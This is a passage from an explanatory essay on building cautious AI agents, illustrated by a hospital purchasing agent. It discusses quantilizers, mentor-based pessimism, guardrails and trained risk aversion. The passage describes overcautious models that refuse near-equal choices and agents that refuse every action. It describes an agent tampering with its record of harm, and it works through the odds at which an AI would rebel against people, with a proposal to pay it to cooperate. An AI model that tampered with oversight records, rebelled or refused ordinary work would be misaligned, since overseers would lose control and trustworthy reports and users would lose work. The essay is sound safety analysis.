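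Whether an option is familiar also depends on how one describes it. The same order is familiar if described as "buying medicine" but new if the description includes the exact time. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the prior determines which descriptions matter, because the guarantee is useful for an event only if the agent initially gives enough probability to the world in which that event brings ruin. For quantilizers, the description matters because increases in probability multiply over repeated choices. Suppose buyers choose equally often between early and late delivery each day, and a quantilizer with q = ½ takes whichever looks better. Each choice is ordinary, since the agent makes it at most twice as often as the buyers do. But ten late deliveries in a row might leave the hospital without insulin. The buyers would do that once in 1,024 ten-day periods, and the agent would do it every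 time if late delivery always looked slightly cheaper. If the designer instead applies the quantilizer to whole ten-day plans, the agent would choose ten late deliveries at most twice as often as the buyers do, but it must rank entire plans in advance.

Refusing to act isn't always safe either. In the slot-machine experiment, the game ended when the guardrail blocked every action. A hospital whose agent refuses every order will run out of medicine. The designer has to estimate the harm of inaction, as with any other option, or give the agent a fallback that somebody has checked, such as the mentor.

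The fallback may be bad. If the hospital chose its wholesaler because the wholesaler bribed an administrator, a trusted distribution built from the hospital's records will favour that wholesaler. The designer can apply Bostrom and Ord's reversal test by asking whether anyone would switch to this wholesaler if the hospital now used another one. The designer can also compare the records with those of other hospitals and let the agent place a few small orders with other wholesalers.

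Finally, someone who controls the evidence can manipulate a cautious agent. Suppose that before any rumours, the agent gave the four world-models probabilities of 68%, 29%, 2% and 1%. With β at 0.95, it would consider only the first two and switch to the new wholesaler. If a competitor then spread enough rumours to shift these probabilities to the 60%, 25%, 12% and 3% in the earlier table, the agent would stay, although an agent using the average would still switch. The new wholesaler could instead invent 500 successful orders so that it no longer looked unfamiliar, so an agent that judges familiarity by counting records needs records that sellers can't create themselves.

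Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts whether harm has occurred, and another predicts whether the record will show harm. The two theories agree as long as the record is accurate, so no evidence can distinguish them before the tampering. If someone falsifies the record, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. A sufficiently cautious agent considers both theories and can avoid the first act of tampering, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

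### Caution as a correction and caution as a value

So far, caution has been a way to limit the harm from bad estimates. But a designer may want an agent to value safe outcomes even when it knows the odds exactly. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* examines what attitudes to risk should guide AI agents and describes this as an underappreciated part of making them behave as intended.

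Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training agents to be risk averse about money and computing power, in case their goals turn out to conflict with ours. Their example is an agent with the utility function

u = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. However rich it gets, its utility never exceeds 1. Suppose it believes that a rebellion would succeed half the time and leave it with almost unlimited resources, and that people would keep a promise to pay it 51% of the time. An offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An agent that cared only about average resources would demand roughly as much as it expected to gain by rebelling.

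The deal fails if the agent thinks it is less likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling, because even an infinite payment would then have a lower expected utility. Very powerful agents may be in that position. A commenter worried that people would then get no warning, since the agent would rebel only when nobody could stop it. Forethought replies that people could pay weaker agents to reveal that they or others have conflicting goals, which would serve as a warning and do less damage.

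Too much risk aversion is also a problem. The agent in the example prefers a 51% chance of $394 to stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success. If its risk aversion coefficient were 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would prefer to steal the $10.

Early results on training are mixed. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, with a description of a risk-averse character that included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained a second copy of each model to answer the same way without the description in its prompt. On reformatted versions of the test, the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on example gambles. For the Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better.

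The largest Gemma model answered without calculating, and it was overcautious on every question where the two options were almost equally good. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. So training can produce a general reluctance, and a designer who checks only whether the model turns down long shots won't notice it.

It is also unclear whether the disposition would persist in much more capable systems. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter said they would be surprised if current techniques could produce it in a superintelligent system. The reply was that nobody can be sure, but the chance of success is high enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

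The table compares what happens to each kind of caution as the agent learns.

| Proposal | What the designer must trust | Does the caution fade with evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | That the familiar option is better, or switching more harmful | Only if someone lowers the margin |
| Quantilizer | The distribution of past behaviour | Only if someone lowers q |
| Pessimism with a mentor | The mentor, and a list that includes the true world | Yes, except for events that have never happened |
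| Infra-Bayesian learning | That at least one hypothesis is true | Yes, except for what the hypotheses leave open |
| Cautious guardrail | The prior and the definition of harm | Yes, if the evidence singles out the true theory |
| Trained risk aversion | That training carries over to high stakes | No, by design |

A correction for noisy estimates should shrink as the estimates improve. If the hospital's agent still applies a large margin after 5,000 successful orders from the new wholesaler, the hospital loses money with no benefit. But the agent shouldn't decide on its own when its estimates are good enough, because an overconfident agent would drop the margin too early. The designer can set the margin from the agent's past errors, measured against results that the agent didn't record.

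An agent's risk aversion should stay, but it should apply to the agent's own pay and not to money it manages for others. An agent with the utility function above would take a sure $70 over an even chance of $10,000. That does little harm when the money is its own pay. If it treated the hospital's budget the same way, it would turn down a trial with an even chance of saving $10,000 for a sure saving of $70. Dhoot and colleagues found that in the Gemma models the trained aversion carried over, though more weakly, to choices about money for somebody else.

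Trained risk aversion can't replace the correction either, because a risk-averse agent still acts on its own estimates. Suppose an agent has searched thousands of plans for rebellion and believes the best one has a 95% chance of success, when the true figure is 40%. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that people will pay what they promise, no offer will persuade it not to rebel. If it had corrected its estimate even to 60%, an offer of about $110 would have been enough.
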